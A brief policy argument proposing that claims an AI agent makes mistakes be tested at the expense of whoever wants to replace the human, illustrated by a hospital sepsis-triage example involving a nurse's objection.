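When someone objects that an agent makes mistakes, policymakers should ask for a test of that claim, and whoever wants to remove the human should pay for it and publish the results. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and a nurse objects that it overlooks sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in elderly people. The hospital can run the agent on past cases of sepsis in elderly patients, including those that nurses caught. If the agent misses some, the nurse was right, even if she also wants to protect her job. If it catches them all and she still objects, the hospital should ask what else she has noticed before concluding that she just wants to keep the work.
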